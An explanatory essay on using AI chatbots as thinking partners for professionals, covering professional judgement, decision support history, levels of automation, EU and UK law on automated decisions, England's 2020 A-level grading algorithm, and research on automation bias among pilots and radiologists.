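# AI as a thinking partner for professionals: supporting judgement without replacing it

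## Professional judgement, reflection and the idea of a thinking partner

An AI thinking partner is an AI system that a person talks with to test, widen or question their own reasoning, while still making the decision themselves. Teachers, doctors, social workers and lawyers can now use ordinary chatbots in this way. These chatbots run on language models, which learn from very large collections of text and reply in plain sentences to what a user types. The idea of a thinking partner comes partly from older work on how professionals judge particular cases and learn from them, which owes much to the American philosopher John Dewey. It also comes from decision support, a branch of computing that management researchers began around 1970 for problems a computer could not settle alone.

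### What makes a judgement professional

A professional judgement is a decision that a trained person makes, and is accountable for, about a particular case that rules do not settle. A doctor makes such a judgement when choosing between two defensible treatments for a frail patient, whereas a clerk who reads a deduction off a tax table does careful work but does not need to make one, because the table settles the matter.

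Wallander and Molander (2014), in *Disentangling Professional Discretion*, describe professional reasoning as two steps. The professional first applies a rule of identification ("if these features occur, this is a case of that type") to information about the case and reaches a diagnosis. A second rule, about what to do with cases of that type, then leads from the diagnosis to an action. Although the word "diagnosis" comes from medicine, the scheme fits a teacher or a social worker equally well. Discretion enters where the rules are weak. A weak rule may only list matters to consider, without fixing how much each of them counts, but it still binds the professional, who would be deciding arbitrarily if they ignored the list.

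They illustrate the scheme with a case from a study of 190 social care professionals in Northern Ireland. A 74-year-old woman, sometimes confused after a minor stroke, is cared for by her daughter, who finds the role stressful and admits to having slapped her twice. The mother consents to an investigation, but the daughter will stop caring for her if one begins, and the area has no day care or respite places. The professionals rated, on scales from 0 to 9, how far they saw this as abuse and how likely they would be to refer it. A professional could rate the case 9 for abuse and still hesitate to refer it.

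Professional judgement is difficult partly because knowledge is missing and partly because aims conflict. Gardner and Shulman (2005), in *The professions in America today*, identify six features common to all professions. One is the capacity to judge under both technical and ethical uncertainty. Another is a commitment to both the client and society, and these obligations can conflict, as they do for a lawyer who must fight for her client and also serve the court.

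Professionals owe reasons for how they use this freedom. Molander, Grimen and Eriksen (2012), in *Professional Discretion and Accountability in the Welfare State*, treat accountability as the justified use of discretionary power and distinguish two ways of securing it. Structural measures narrow the range of choices open to a professional or constrain behaviour within it, while epistemic measures aim to improve the reasoning behind those choices. A tool that questions a teacher's reasoning would be an epistemic measure, whereas one that decides for her would reduce her discretion.

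Some critics would welcome professionals having less discretion. Wallander and Molander note that wide discretion can make the treatment of citizens unequal and unpredictable, and research going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl's work of 1954 has shown that simple statistical models can predict better than experts who assess cases one by one. This research seriously challenges expert judgement in the diagnostic step, where much of the task is to work out what will probably happen. It helps less with the step from diagnosis to action, where someone must also decide which outcome matters more.

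### Reflection during the work and after it

Dewey (1910), in *How We Think*, defined reflective thought as "active, persistent, and careful consideration" of a belief in the light of its grounds and consequences. It involves a state of perplexity or doubt, and a search for further facts that will either support the belief or overturn it. Dewey thought people have no need to reflect when they face no difficulty. His example is a traveller who comes to a fork in an unfamiliar road. The traveller can pick a branch and trust to luck, or look for evidence by searching his memory, walking a little way down each road or climbing a tree.

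Dewey contrasted reflective thought with beliefs that people pick up from tradition, instruction or imitation without examining the grounds. He called these beliefs prejudices, meaning prejudgements, though he accepted that their grounds might be adequate. His example was the inherited belief in a flat Earth, which he contrasted with Columbus's reasoned belief in a round one. Educated Europeans had in fact known the Earth's shape for many centuries, but the distinction still holds, because a reasoned conclusion differs in kind from an inherited one even when the reasoned one turns out to be wrong. By the same standard, a doctor who accepts a correct suggestion from a machine without asking what supports it holds a prejudgement that happens to be true.

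Donald Schön, a philosopher who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), applied the study of reflection to professional work in *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983). He watched architects, psychotherapists, engineers and managers at work, and he rejected the view that professionals apply science to ready-made problems, arguing that they first have to work out what the problem is. Most of the time they rely on skill that they cannot fully put into words. When something surprises them, they begin to rethink what they are doing while they are doing it, which Schön called reflection-in-action. Reflection-on-action comes afterwards, when the practitioner reviews a finished case to learn something for the next one. Professional reflection includes both and means examining one's own practice, during or after the event, in order to change it.

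The boundary between the two depends on how long a person can still affect the outcome. A teacher with thirty children in front of her may have only a few seconds and cannot stop to consult a chatbot, while an architect may have months. Many professional decisions lie in between, with days or weeks in which a conversation could still change what happens.

Teacher educators have begun to fit AI into this scheme. *Guideline 8*, a page of advice for language teachers that draws on Schön, adds reflection-for-action, which takes place before a lesson. A teacher might have an AI draft a tightly guided version and an open-ended version of the same activity and then compare them. After a lesson, the AI might transcribe a classroom exchange and offer competing explanations of it. During the lesson, however, the teacher reflects without AI's help as she watches how pupils are getting on with a chatbot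 and steps in when the talk drifts.

Tammets and Ley (2023), in *Integrating AI tools in teacher professional learning*, use the concept of professional vision to describe how teachers interpret a classroom. Teachers notice what matters in the room, then reason about it by describing the situation, explaining it and predicting what will follow. They tend to find explaining and predicting hard, and experienced teachers reason more deeply about what they notice. Tammets and Ley argue that AI could help with both noticing and reasoning, provided that training goes with it. Their paper is conceptual, with an illustrative case, so it gives a reason to test the idea but no experimental results.

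### Where decision support comes from

Decision support means information, analysis, questions or advice given to a person who then decides. The term comes from management research. In *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, Gorry and Scott Morton (1971) asked why computers had done so little to change how managers made decisions after fifteen years in industry. They concluded that firms had put nearly all their effort into one sort of problem.

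Gorry and Scott Morton borrowed a distinction from the economist Herbert Simon and renamed its two ends "structured" and "unstructured". Simon had divided problem solving into intelligence (finding that something calls for a decision), design (working out possible courses of action) and choice. He noted that these phases were close to stages Dewey had described: what is the problem, what are the alternatives, and which is best? In a fully structured problem, a rule covers every phase. In stock control, the standard example, a formula gives the quantity to order when the number of parts on the shelf drops below a set level, and the computer can place the order without human involvement. When no phase has such a rule, a person has to supply the judgement, the evaluation and even the definition of the problem, and the most a computer could do in 1971 was give access to data and display it usefully.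 Gorry and Scott Morton thought interactive systems were most promising for semi-structured problems, in which one or two of the three phases have no such rule.

Two of their observations still hold. They argued that managers mostly had enough information but lacked good ways of thinking about it, so a useful system would partly educate its user. They also saw that the line between structured and unstructured problems moves. Reordering stock had once been skilled work for a well-paid middle manager, but by 1971 a formula did it better, on average, for standard items.

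Keen and Scott Morton (1978) gave the best-known definition of decision support systems. Jarvis, in *Decision Support Systems*, a survey written for the US Army in the same year, quotes its three parts: the systems assist managers with semi-structured tasks, "support, rather than replace, managerial judgement", and aim to make decisions more effective, which is a different goal from making them faster or cheaper. The definition was about managers, but it extended easily to professionals. Barbarie (1981), in *What are Decision Support Systems?*, gave professionals who serve clients as an example of semi-structured work. A bank's investment officer has to follow rules and also use judgement, so the bank can neither automate the job nor leave it entirely to the officer's discretion.

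Scott Morton (1978), in *Some Perspectives on Computerized Management Decision Making Systems*, distinguished making a decision from supporting one. Some large companies already let a computer decide whether to extend credit to a customer. Chess, he thought, needed decision support instead, because no program of the time could challenge a good player. He imagined a helper that would draw on a store of great moves in the opening, only point out obvious moves and pitfalls and answer the player's "what if" questions in the middle game, and take over the endgame by exhaustive search. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. Such a helper still makes sense for someone who wants to play chess, but the reason is no longer that computers play badly.

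### What language models added

Jarvis's survey lists "conversational" as a characteristic of decision support systems, meaning only that the user typed commands that resembled English. Designers also had to know in advance what decision the system would support. Gorry and Scott Morton thought it essential to model the decision process before designing the system, which required analysts to spend a good deal of time with the managers concerned.

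A language model needs no such preparation. A teacher can describe a child or a disappointing lesson in her own words and get a relevant reply. The model can also help with the phases that the older systems left to people, by suggesting what the problem might be or listing options the teacher had not considered. It can criticise a plan or ask the teacher questions. In the sample prompt in *Guideline 8*, the teacher casts the AI as a "critical friend" and experienced language educator, describes a debate lesson in which students used a chatbot to think up arguments, and asks for probing questions about what worked, what to change and how the AI affected the lesson. The teacher still interprets the lesson. The page reports no trial of the prompt, so it is unclear whether teachers who use it go on to teach differently.

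Language models are also harder to check than earlier tools such as a reorder formula, which anyone could verify line by line. A model's reply may mix true and false statements in the same confident tone, and the model has only the information about a case that the user has typed or uploaded. Users can therefore easily fall into automation bias, giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves.

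### Three ways to use one, with an invented case

A professional can use a language model to get an answer, to get evidence, or to have her own reasoning questioned.

A primary teacher must decide by Friday whether to refer a nine-year-old boy for extra reading support. She has his test scores, her own notes and a language model. On a standardised reading test, where 100 is average for his age and the standard deviation is 15, he scored 96 in September and 87 in January. The school asks teachers to consider referral for any child who scores below 85 "or whose progress gives concern". According to her notes, he reads aloud haltingly and guesses at long words, yet retells a story well after hearing it. He missed two weeks in November with flu. The support group has one free place and meets during science, his favourite lesson. She will have to explain her decision to his parents and to the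 colleague who runs the group.

The school's rule does not settle this. His score is above the cut-off, and "gives concern" leaves the weighing to her.

Suppose she wants an answer, so she types in the scores and notes, without his name, and asks whether to refer him. The model recommends referral, citing the fall in his score, his halting reading and the harm a delay could do. In one reply, it has gone through both steps that Wallander and Molander describe, from information to diagnosis and from diagnosis to action. She can still disagree, and a busy teacher may have good reason to want a recommendation. But if she adopts it unchanged, the reasons she gives the parents will have come from the model along with the conclusion, and it is fair to ask when the model's support became the decision.

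She could instead ask for evidence, such as how much a nine-point fall means on this test. If the test manual gives a reliability of 0.9, the standard error of a single score is 15 × √(1 − 0.9), or about 4.7 points, and the standard error of a difference between two scores is √2 times that, or about 6.7. A fall of nine points or more would then occur by chance in roughly one in eleven children whose reading had not slipped. She can check this arithmetic, and the decision is still hers. But the choice of evidence can still favour one conclusion. It is equally true that about four children in ten scored below him in September and only about two in ten in January, which sounds much more worrying.

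She has to set out her reasoning before the model can question it. She writes that she plans to wait until Easter because the flu probably explains the fall, and asks for the weakest points in that view, without a recommendation. The model asks what recovery she should have seen since December if illness was the cause, and whether she has ever heard him read without an audience. Going back to her notes, she finds that every remark about halting reading comes from sessions in front of the class, so on Wednesday she listens to him read alone for ten minutes. She is doing what Dewey's traveller does when he climbs the tree. This use fits the term "thinking partner" best, though it also takes her the most time.

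The three uses overlap in practice. After several questions, the teacher may ask for an answer by typing "so what would you do?" The model can also give an answer she hasn't asked for. Most teachers would hear "Have you considered what another lost term would do to him?" as a recommendation, even though it is phrased as a question.

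## When support becomes the decision

### Stages and levels of automation

The wording of a model's reply is a poor guide to whether the model has supported a decision or made one. Engineers who study automation look at the task instead. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that people share with machines into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

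A teacher might have to decide by Friday whether to refer a nine-year-old for extra reading support. A school database could gather his test scores and attendance, a model could estimate whether the fall in his score will last and recommend referral, and another program could book the place and write to his parents. The school might automate the gathering completely and leave the letter to the teacher. Reaching a diagnosis from the information is part of the analysis stage, and deciding how to act on it is part of the choice stage, so a tool that only diagnoses still does a large part of the professional's work.

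For the choosing and acting stages, they used a ten-level scale that Sheridan and William Verplank had devised in 1978 for remote-controlled undersea vehicles. Here is how the referral would work at each level.

| Level | What the computer does | The reading referral |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Gives no help | The teacher works from her own notes |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | It lists referral, a retest, a hearing check, a wait until Easter and so on |
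| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It shows only referral and a retest in March |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It recommends referral |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It fills in the form and sends it when she clicks "approve" |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It sends the form at four on Friday unless she stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It sends the form and emails her a copy |
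| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | It records the referral in a log that she can look up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it selects the case for notice | It emails her about cases it rates as unusual |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | She finds out when he is missing from science |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters more than it looks. The teacher's screen might be nearly identical at both levels, but if she is ill on Friday, the boy stays in class at level 5 and is referred at level 6.

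Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens advised designers to judge a level of automation first by its effect on the person, including workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and then by how reliable the machine is and how serious a wrong action would be. A school could reasonably let a program reorder exercise books at level 10 but keep referrals at level 4 or below.

### What a signature proves

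The scale describes what a system permits, but people working at the same level can differ greatly in how much they think. Two teachers each click "approve" on a referral at level 5. One has listened to the boy read alone and looked back through her notes. The other has approved thirty forms in ten minutes. Both have signed and will have to answer for the result, but only the first can give reasons she worked out herself.

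Agreement with the machine doesn't prove that a teacher has deferred to it. Suppose a tool gives the right yes-or-no answer in 90 cases out of 100 and a teacher working alone does equally well. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree in 82 cases out of 100 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). A school whose teachers agree with the tool in 99 cases out of 100 therefore has reason to look closer. Even that rate doesn't prove deference, because a teacher and a tool may well find the same cases hard and make the same mistakes. The school can learn more from the cases where the tool was wrong.

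### Four hard cases

A marking program reads an essay and enters 6 out of 10 in the box where the teacher would type a mark. If she moves on to the next essay, the pupil gets 6. A mark that stands unless she changes it is at level 6, though the screen may call it a "suggested mark", which sounds like level 4. Even if she changes it to 7, she may have judged only how far to move from 6, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

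The machine's decisions are harder to see in a ranked list. Suppose a school of 600 pupils uses software to rank them by their risk of falling behind in reading, and the coordinator has time to read the top 30 files, from which she chooses 12 children for support. She decides about those 30, but the software has decided about the other 570 at level 10, because nobody looks at them. If 20 pupils need help and 14 of them are in the top 30, she could judge every file she reads perfectly and still never see the other six, and her records would not show this. Spot checks would help little. If she also read five random files from below the cut, she would have about a one in twenty chance of finding any of the six, and she would need to read about sixty for an even chance. Asking class teachers to nominate children before they see the list would probably work better.

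A summary can shape a decision even if it contains no recommendation. The teacher asks a model to condense two terms of notes on the boy, and it leaves out his two weeks of flu. She reads the summary carefully, forms her own view and refers him. By the levels of the choice stage, the model did nothing, but its omission may have determined her decision at the analysis stage. She may remember the flu if she wrote the notes herself, but a colleague who inherits the file in September won't have that memory.

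The software might let a teacher accept a recommended referral with one click but require a written paragraph, which the head teacher will read, to refuse it. At five minutes a paragraph, a teacher who doubts six recommendations in a batch of twenty would need half an hour to refuse them. The rule has a decent purpose, since a refusal may deprive a child of help and writing reasons down can expose bad ones. But accepting a referral can also do harm, and the rule requires no reasons for that. The school could ask for one line of explanation for either choice, or for a paragraph on a random sample of acceptances and refusals.

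### Questions a school can test

These cases suggest four questions that a school could put to any tool, and it could answer each of them by observation.

The easiest way to tell whether a professional formed her own view is to look for a note she made before she saw the machine's output, like the teacher's plan to wait until Easter. If there is no note, a colleague can ask for her reasons with the machine's text out of sight. The default mark does badly on this test because it is in the box before she reads the essay.

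To catch an error, a teacher needs enough time and information. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, says overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (quoted in Hindi, 2025, *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*). A school can compare the minutes a teacher has with the minutes the file takes to read. It can also plant a few known errors and count how many she catches, a useful check because reviewers in experiments miss many errors. The ranked list and the summary both lack the information she would need to find an error, so more time with the same screen would not help.

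Someone can check how much harder it is for a professional to disagree with the tool than to agree with it by counting the clicks and minutes each takes, and by finding out whether managers see a list of the staff who override the tool most often.

Does the professional who must explain the result to the person affected know the reasons for it? The boy's parents will ask his teacher. If she can tell them only that the system flagged him, she is accountable for a decision whose reasons she doesn't know.

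### How the law answers

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The word "solely" leaves an obvious loophole, since an organisation could put one person at the end of the process and call the decision human.

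The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), narrowed that way out in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about credit scores. A lender had turned down a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and argued that its clients made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when a score was too low. On those facts, the CJEU held that producing the score was itself the decision, because the score played "a determining role".

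The judges gave two reasons that also apply in other settings. If a score counted only as a preparatory act, companies could avoid Article 22 by splitting the work between two firms. The person affected would also get no explanation, because the agency would owe her none and the bank generally wouldn't have one. Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent, and each exception requires safeguards.

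By the same reasoning, if a company scored children for reading difficulty and schools referred nearly everyone above a set score, the company's score could count as the decision. A court would have to find that the referral affected the child significantly. Such an effect is clearer for a grade that decides a university place than for a term of reading support. The ruling is less useful for judging a single teacher who once follows a chatbot's advice, because it rested on banks following the score almost every time.

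The United Kingdom has taken a different approach. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, and the new rules came fully into force on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as how well a child will read. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An organisation may let a machine make a significant decision alone if it tells the person about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene.

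The Act is stricter about sensitive data such as health information, and school records contain a lot of it. The boy's file mentions flu. If a system referred him on its own, partly because of that note, and the referral counted as significant, the school would need explicit consent or a legal basis that serves a substantial public interest.

Nobody yet knows exactly how much involvement is "meaningful". Ministers can make regulations declaring that certain arrangements do or do not count, and the data protection regulator opened a consultation on new guidance on 31 March 2026. The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services, under which a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. The teacher who approves thirty forms in ten minutes has that opportunity with each form, but it would be difficult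 to call her involvement meaningful.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the tool before anyone uses it on a case. In education, it classes four uses of AI as high-risk: deciding admissions, evaluating what students have learned, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and watching for cheating in tests. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Schools that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These duties come closest to addressing whether a teacher could discover an error.

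Schools and their suppliers do not have to meet these duties yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the listed uses, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. The preamble gives late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as the reasons. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and that the delay covers AI used in education. According to the law firm Steptoe, the new date for these uses is 2 December 2027, and the delay applies to Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 14. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

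The Omnibus also softened a duty that matters for oversight. Organisations previously had to ensure their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

Some educational tools will escape the high-risk rules even after December 2027. Under Article 6, a listed system can fall outside the high-risk class if, for instance, it only does a preparatory task for an assessment. A system that profiles people can't use this exemption, according to the text in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, and a company that claims the exemption must document why. So a program that ranks pupils by risk would count as high-risk. One that only summarises a pupil's file might not, although its summary could leave out the flu. The CJEU refused to treat SCHUFA's score as merely preparatory because of what banks did with it, whereas the AI Act's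 exemption depends mostly on what the maker intends the tool to do.

Ordinary chatbots raise a further problem because their makers sell them for almost everything. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats a general-purpose system as high-risk if its maker presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. The draft also warns that anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk may take on the maker's duties, which could apply to a school that made a chatbot its standard referral tool. The Commission published the draft for comment in May 2026, and even the final guidelines will not bind the courts.

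### England's A-level grades in 2020

England tried something close to level 10 on a whole year group. When the Covid-19 pandemic closed schools in March 2020, the government cancelled the summer exams, including A-levels, the school-leaving exams on which universities base most offers. To award grades without exams, the regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers for a "centre assessment grade", the grade each student would most likely have achieved if teaching had continued (Ofqual, *Executive summary*, 2020). Teachers also ranked their students in each subject.

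A formula then calculated how many of each grade a school should get, mainly from its results in earlier years and its students' earlier exam marks, and assigned the grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. The formula did not use the grades teachers had submitted if a school had more than about fifteen entrants in a subject, and gave them full weight only in very small groups.

Students got their results on 13 August. Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020) reported that the formula had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades and raised 2.26%. Most of the lowered results fell by one grade, but Research Professional News reported that 3.3% of results fell by two grades and 0.2% by three or more.

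The government denied that it had ignored teachers. On The Education Hub (2020), the Department for Education's blog, it described teachers as "at the centre of the process" and pointed out that 60% of students had received the grade their teachers proposed. But in large classes the formula did not use the proposed grades, so the matches there were coincidences, although teachers' rankings did affect which student got which grade. Three days before results day, Ofqual had argued in *Looking ahead to A level results* (2020) that adjusting teachers' judgements was not "downgrading" because those judgements were just one part of the arrangements. According to a statement by the data protection regulator that August, Ofqual also maintained that no automated decision took place because teachers and exam board staff were involved. That position would have been harder to defend after the SCHUFA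 ruling. People had supplied some of the inputs, but no one who knew the student looked at the output before it became a grade.

The arrangement did well on only the first of the four questions. Teachers had formed their own views from a good deal of evidence. They could have spotted many of the errors, but saw the grades too late to prevent them. Disagreeing was close to impossible because the grounds for appeal were narrow. *A-Levels 2020* (2020), published by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank, called for a wider right of appeal to "restore the academic judgment of teachers overturned by a statistical algorithm". Teachers also had to face the students on results day, with grades they had not chosen and could not fully explain.

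The formula's grades lasted four days. On 17 August Roger Taylor, chair of the regulator Ofqual, announced that it would award the grades teachers had submitted (Ofqual, 2020). Students kept the formula's grade if it was higher (FE News, *Ofqual Guide to GCSE results 2020*, 2020).

The teachers' grades were not necessarily more accurate than the formula's. Teachers were probably generous on the whole. They had put 37.7% of A-level grades at A or A*, the two highest, against 27.6% after the formula, and Ofqual had warned that unstandardised grades would damage confidence in the results. Because there were no exams, nobody can check which individual grades were right. The formula kept the national spread of grades steady, but unlike the teachers, it could not identify an exceptional student in a school that had never had one.

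### Does human oversight make bad systems respectable?

Green (2021) extends the argument to the legal remedy itself. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examines 41 policies that call for a person to oversee a government algorithm. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that staff may override the algorithm, and others require meaningful human involvement. Green argues that all of them assume people can provide this oversight, and that the evidence suggests they can't.

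Green argues that a rule against solely automated decisions does harm by inviting an agency to add a person who rubber-stamps the output. The agency can then adopt a flawed or contested tool and point to that person as the safeguard. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on a front-line worker who did not choose the tool and had little chance of correcting it, and not on the company that sold it or the managers who bought it. Green would move the burden to institutions by first requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan before the agency could adopt it.

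One reply to Green is that lawmakers and judges have partly closed the rubber-stamping loophole. The test is how strongly people rely on a score under the SCHUFA ruling, and whether their involvement is meaningful under the UK Act, so a bare signature should no longer be enough under either. This answers Green's complaint about the word "solely" but not his deeper one, because a conscientious teacher with enough time may still miss the error. Green allows that better design could help, and mentions training, written justification for overrides, and cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can see or accept advice. But if only overrides need written justification, the requirement discourages the disagreement that oversight depends on, as the referral software showed.

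Another reply is that Green's evidence bears most directly on staff who check a machine's outputs as they come in. The safeguards in the GDPR and the UK Act also give people the right to contest a decision after it has been made, and a reviewer who hears a parent explain the flu has information the machine never had. Such review could be valuable even if routine checking is not, although it reaches only people who know they can complain and have the confidence to do so. Whether giving a human the final say makes decisions more accurate overall is a separate empirical question, and the answer varies with the task.

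Green's remedy can fail too. Ofqual received more than 12,000 responses when it consulted on its plans for 2020, but the grading system still collapsed within a week of the results. Green could fairly answer that a consultation is weaker than public approval, and that Ofqual never had to show beforehand that appeals would catch the formula's mistakes. A school can gather that sort of evidence without waiting for a legislature to require it. Before buying a referral tool, it can give its teachers old cases with errors planted in the tool's advice, allow them the time they would have in an ordinary week, and count how many errors they find.

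## How automation bias arises and how large it is among professionals

In the 1990s, psychologists began testing how people respond to deliberate errors in a machine's advice, and many of the first experiments used flight simulators. Airliners by then carried computers that monitored the engines, steered the route and diagnosed faults. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues described simulated flights in which airline pilots could make two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong machine advice, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because a message reports a fire. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a crew flies at the wrong altitude because no alarm sounds. The researchers attributed both kinds to people using the machine's signals as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking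 and processing", which in a cockpit means reading the warning panel without checking the instruments.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none. The 80 volunteers were students flying a basic simulator, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). Half of them had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The students without the computer did better overall. *Automation*, a report on the research for NASA, notes that both groups faced the same events, so the omission errors came from having the aid and not from general carelessness. When the aid worked properly, the students who had it did modestly better than those who did not.

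Mosier and colleagues also tested whether accountability would help, and found that telling pilots they would have to answer for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable did check the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. But careful people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check, so this doesn't prove that a sense of responsibility prevents mistakes. Some pilots also "remembered" signs confirming what the automation indicated, although the simulator had never shown them. Staff who are asked why they followed a tool may therefore misremember the evidence they had.

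### How advice turns into an error

The teacher in the earlier example must decide by Friday whether to refer a nine-year-old for reading support. She opens his file and sees a recommendation to refer him.

The recommendation becomes an anchor. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1974 that even an irrelevant number pulls later estimates towards it, and this recommendation is about the boy himself. She might otherwise have asked what he needs, but now she asks whether there is any reason not to refer him, and she refers him unless she finds one.

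She then searches less, because people tend to stop looking when they have enough to settle a question, and the recommendation has already supplied most of an answer. She finds in her notes that he reads haltingly, which fits the recommendation, and closes the file before she reaches the entry about flu. This need not be laziness, since the school bought the tool to save her effort, and if it has been right in nineteen cases out of twenty, nearly every check she makes will turn out to be unnecessary.

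Responsibility also begins to feel shared. If the referral proves to be a mistake, she can say that the system recommended it. She still has to answer for the decision, but she no longer feels that she will answer for it alone, so she loses one motive for reading the remaining pages. There is less evidence for this step than for the others, and it comes largely from the pilots' self-reports.

An omission error can happen without any recommendation from the tool. If the tool flags five children in a class, the teacher may assume that a child it didn't flag needs no attention and never open his file. Omission errors may be harder to catch because she has no advice to question.

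### Weight on advice and the four outcomes

Researchers measure how far advice moves a numerical judgement with a ratio called weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final judgement − first judgement) ÷ (advice − first judgement)

A teacher gives an essay 60 out of 100, a marking program proposes 70, and she settles on 65. Her weight on advice is (65 − 60) ÷ (70 − 60), or 0.5. It would be 0 if she stayed at 60 and 1 if she moved to 70. If she resented the program and dropped the mark to 58, it would be −0.2. If the program had also proposed 60, the formula would divide by zero, so researchers must leave such cases out, even though the program's agreement may have stopped her from reading the essay again.

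When two independent judges are equally good, averaging their opinions is sensible, so 0.5 is a reasonable benchmark for the weight a person gives to advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) note in *Stuck on Suggestions* that people usually move only about 30% of the way towards advice. They also cite a study in which general practitioners estimating cancer risk with AI help moved about 54% of the way. But this weight doesn't show whether following the advice made the judgement more accurate. If the essay deserves 70, a weight of 0.5 is too low, and if it deserves 55, any positive weight makes the mark worse.

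For yes-or-no decisions, researchers sort the results by whether the advice was right and whether the person followed it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, use these four categories:

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person follows it | Correct use | Automation bias (a commission error) |
| The person rejects it | Algorithm aversion | Correct rejection |

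Algorithm aversion means rejecting machine advice that is good enough to follow, often after seeing the machine make a mistake. It can be as deadly as automation bias. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

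The labels in the table are less reliable than they look. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a study of trainees in breast imaging, counted an answer as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion, but some trainees would have made the same mistake without AI. To show that the advice caused an error, researchers need to know what the person, or a similar person, would have decided alone.

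### Radiologists reading mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues reported an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. The radiologists placed each image in a category of BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from normal to very probably cancer and guides the patient's further care. For each image, they saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers controlled these suggestions, making the first ten correct and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

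| Experience | Radiologists | Correct category when the AI was right | Correct category when the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Even they chose the wrong category more than half the time when the AI suggested a wrong one. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high, an error that could send a healthy woman for further tests.

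The drop from 79.7% to 19.8% isn't a measure of how much bad advice reduced accuracy, because the two figures come from different images. Nobody in the experiment read the mammograms without suggestions, a limitation that the researchers acknowledged, as Diagnostic Imaging reported. If the inexperienced radiologists would have put 60% of the 12 images with wrong suggestions in the right category on their own, the suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 40 percentage points. If they would have managed only 40%, the reduction was about 20 points.

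A later British experiment had the missing baseline. In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues asked ten readers from the National Health Service's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to examine 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 healthy women for whom it had raised false alarms. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% (ten of 14) alone to 39% (five or six of 14) with the AI.

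These were omission errors. Eye tracking showed that readers made 0.47 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) per second on these images without the AI and 0.44 with it. This drop is small compared with the large fall in sensitivity, so reduced looking can explain only part of that fall.

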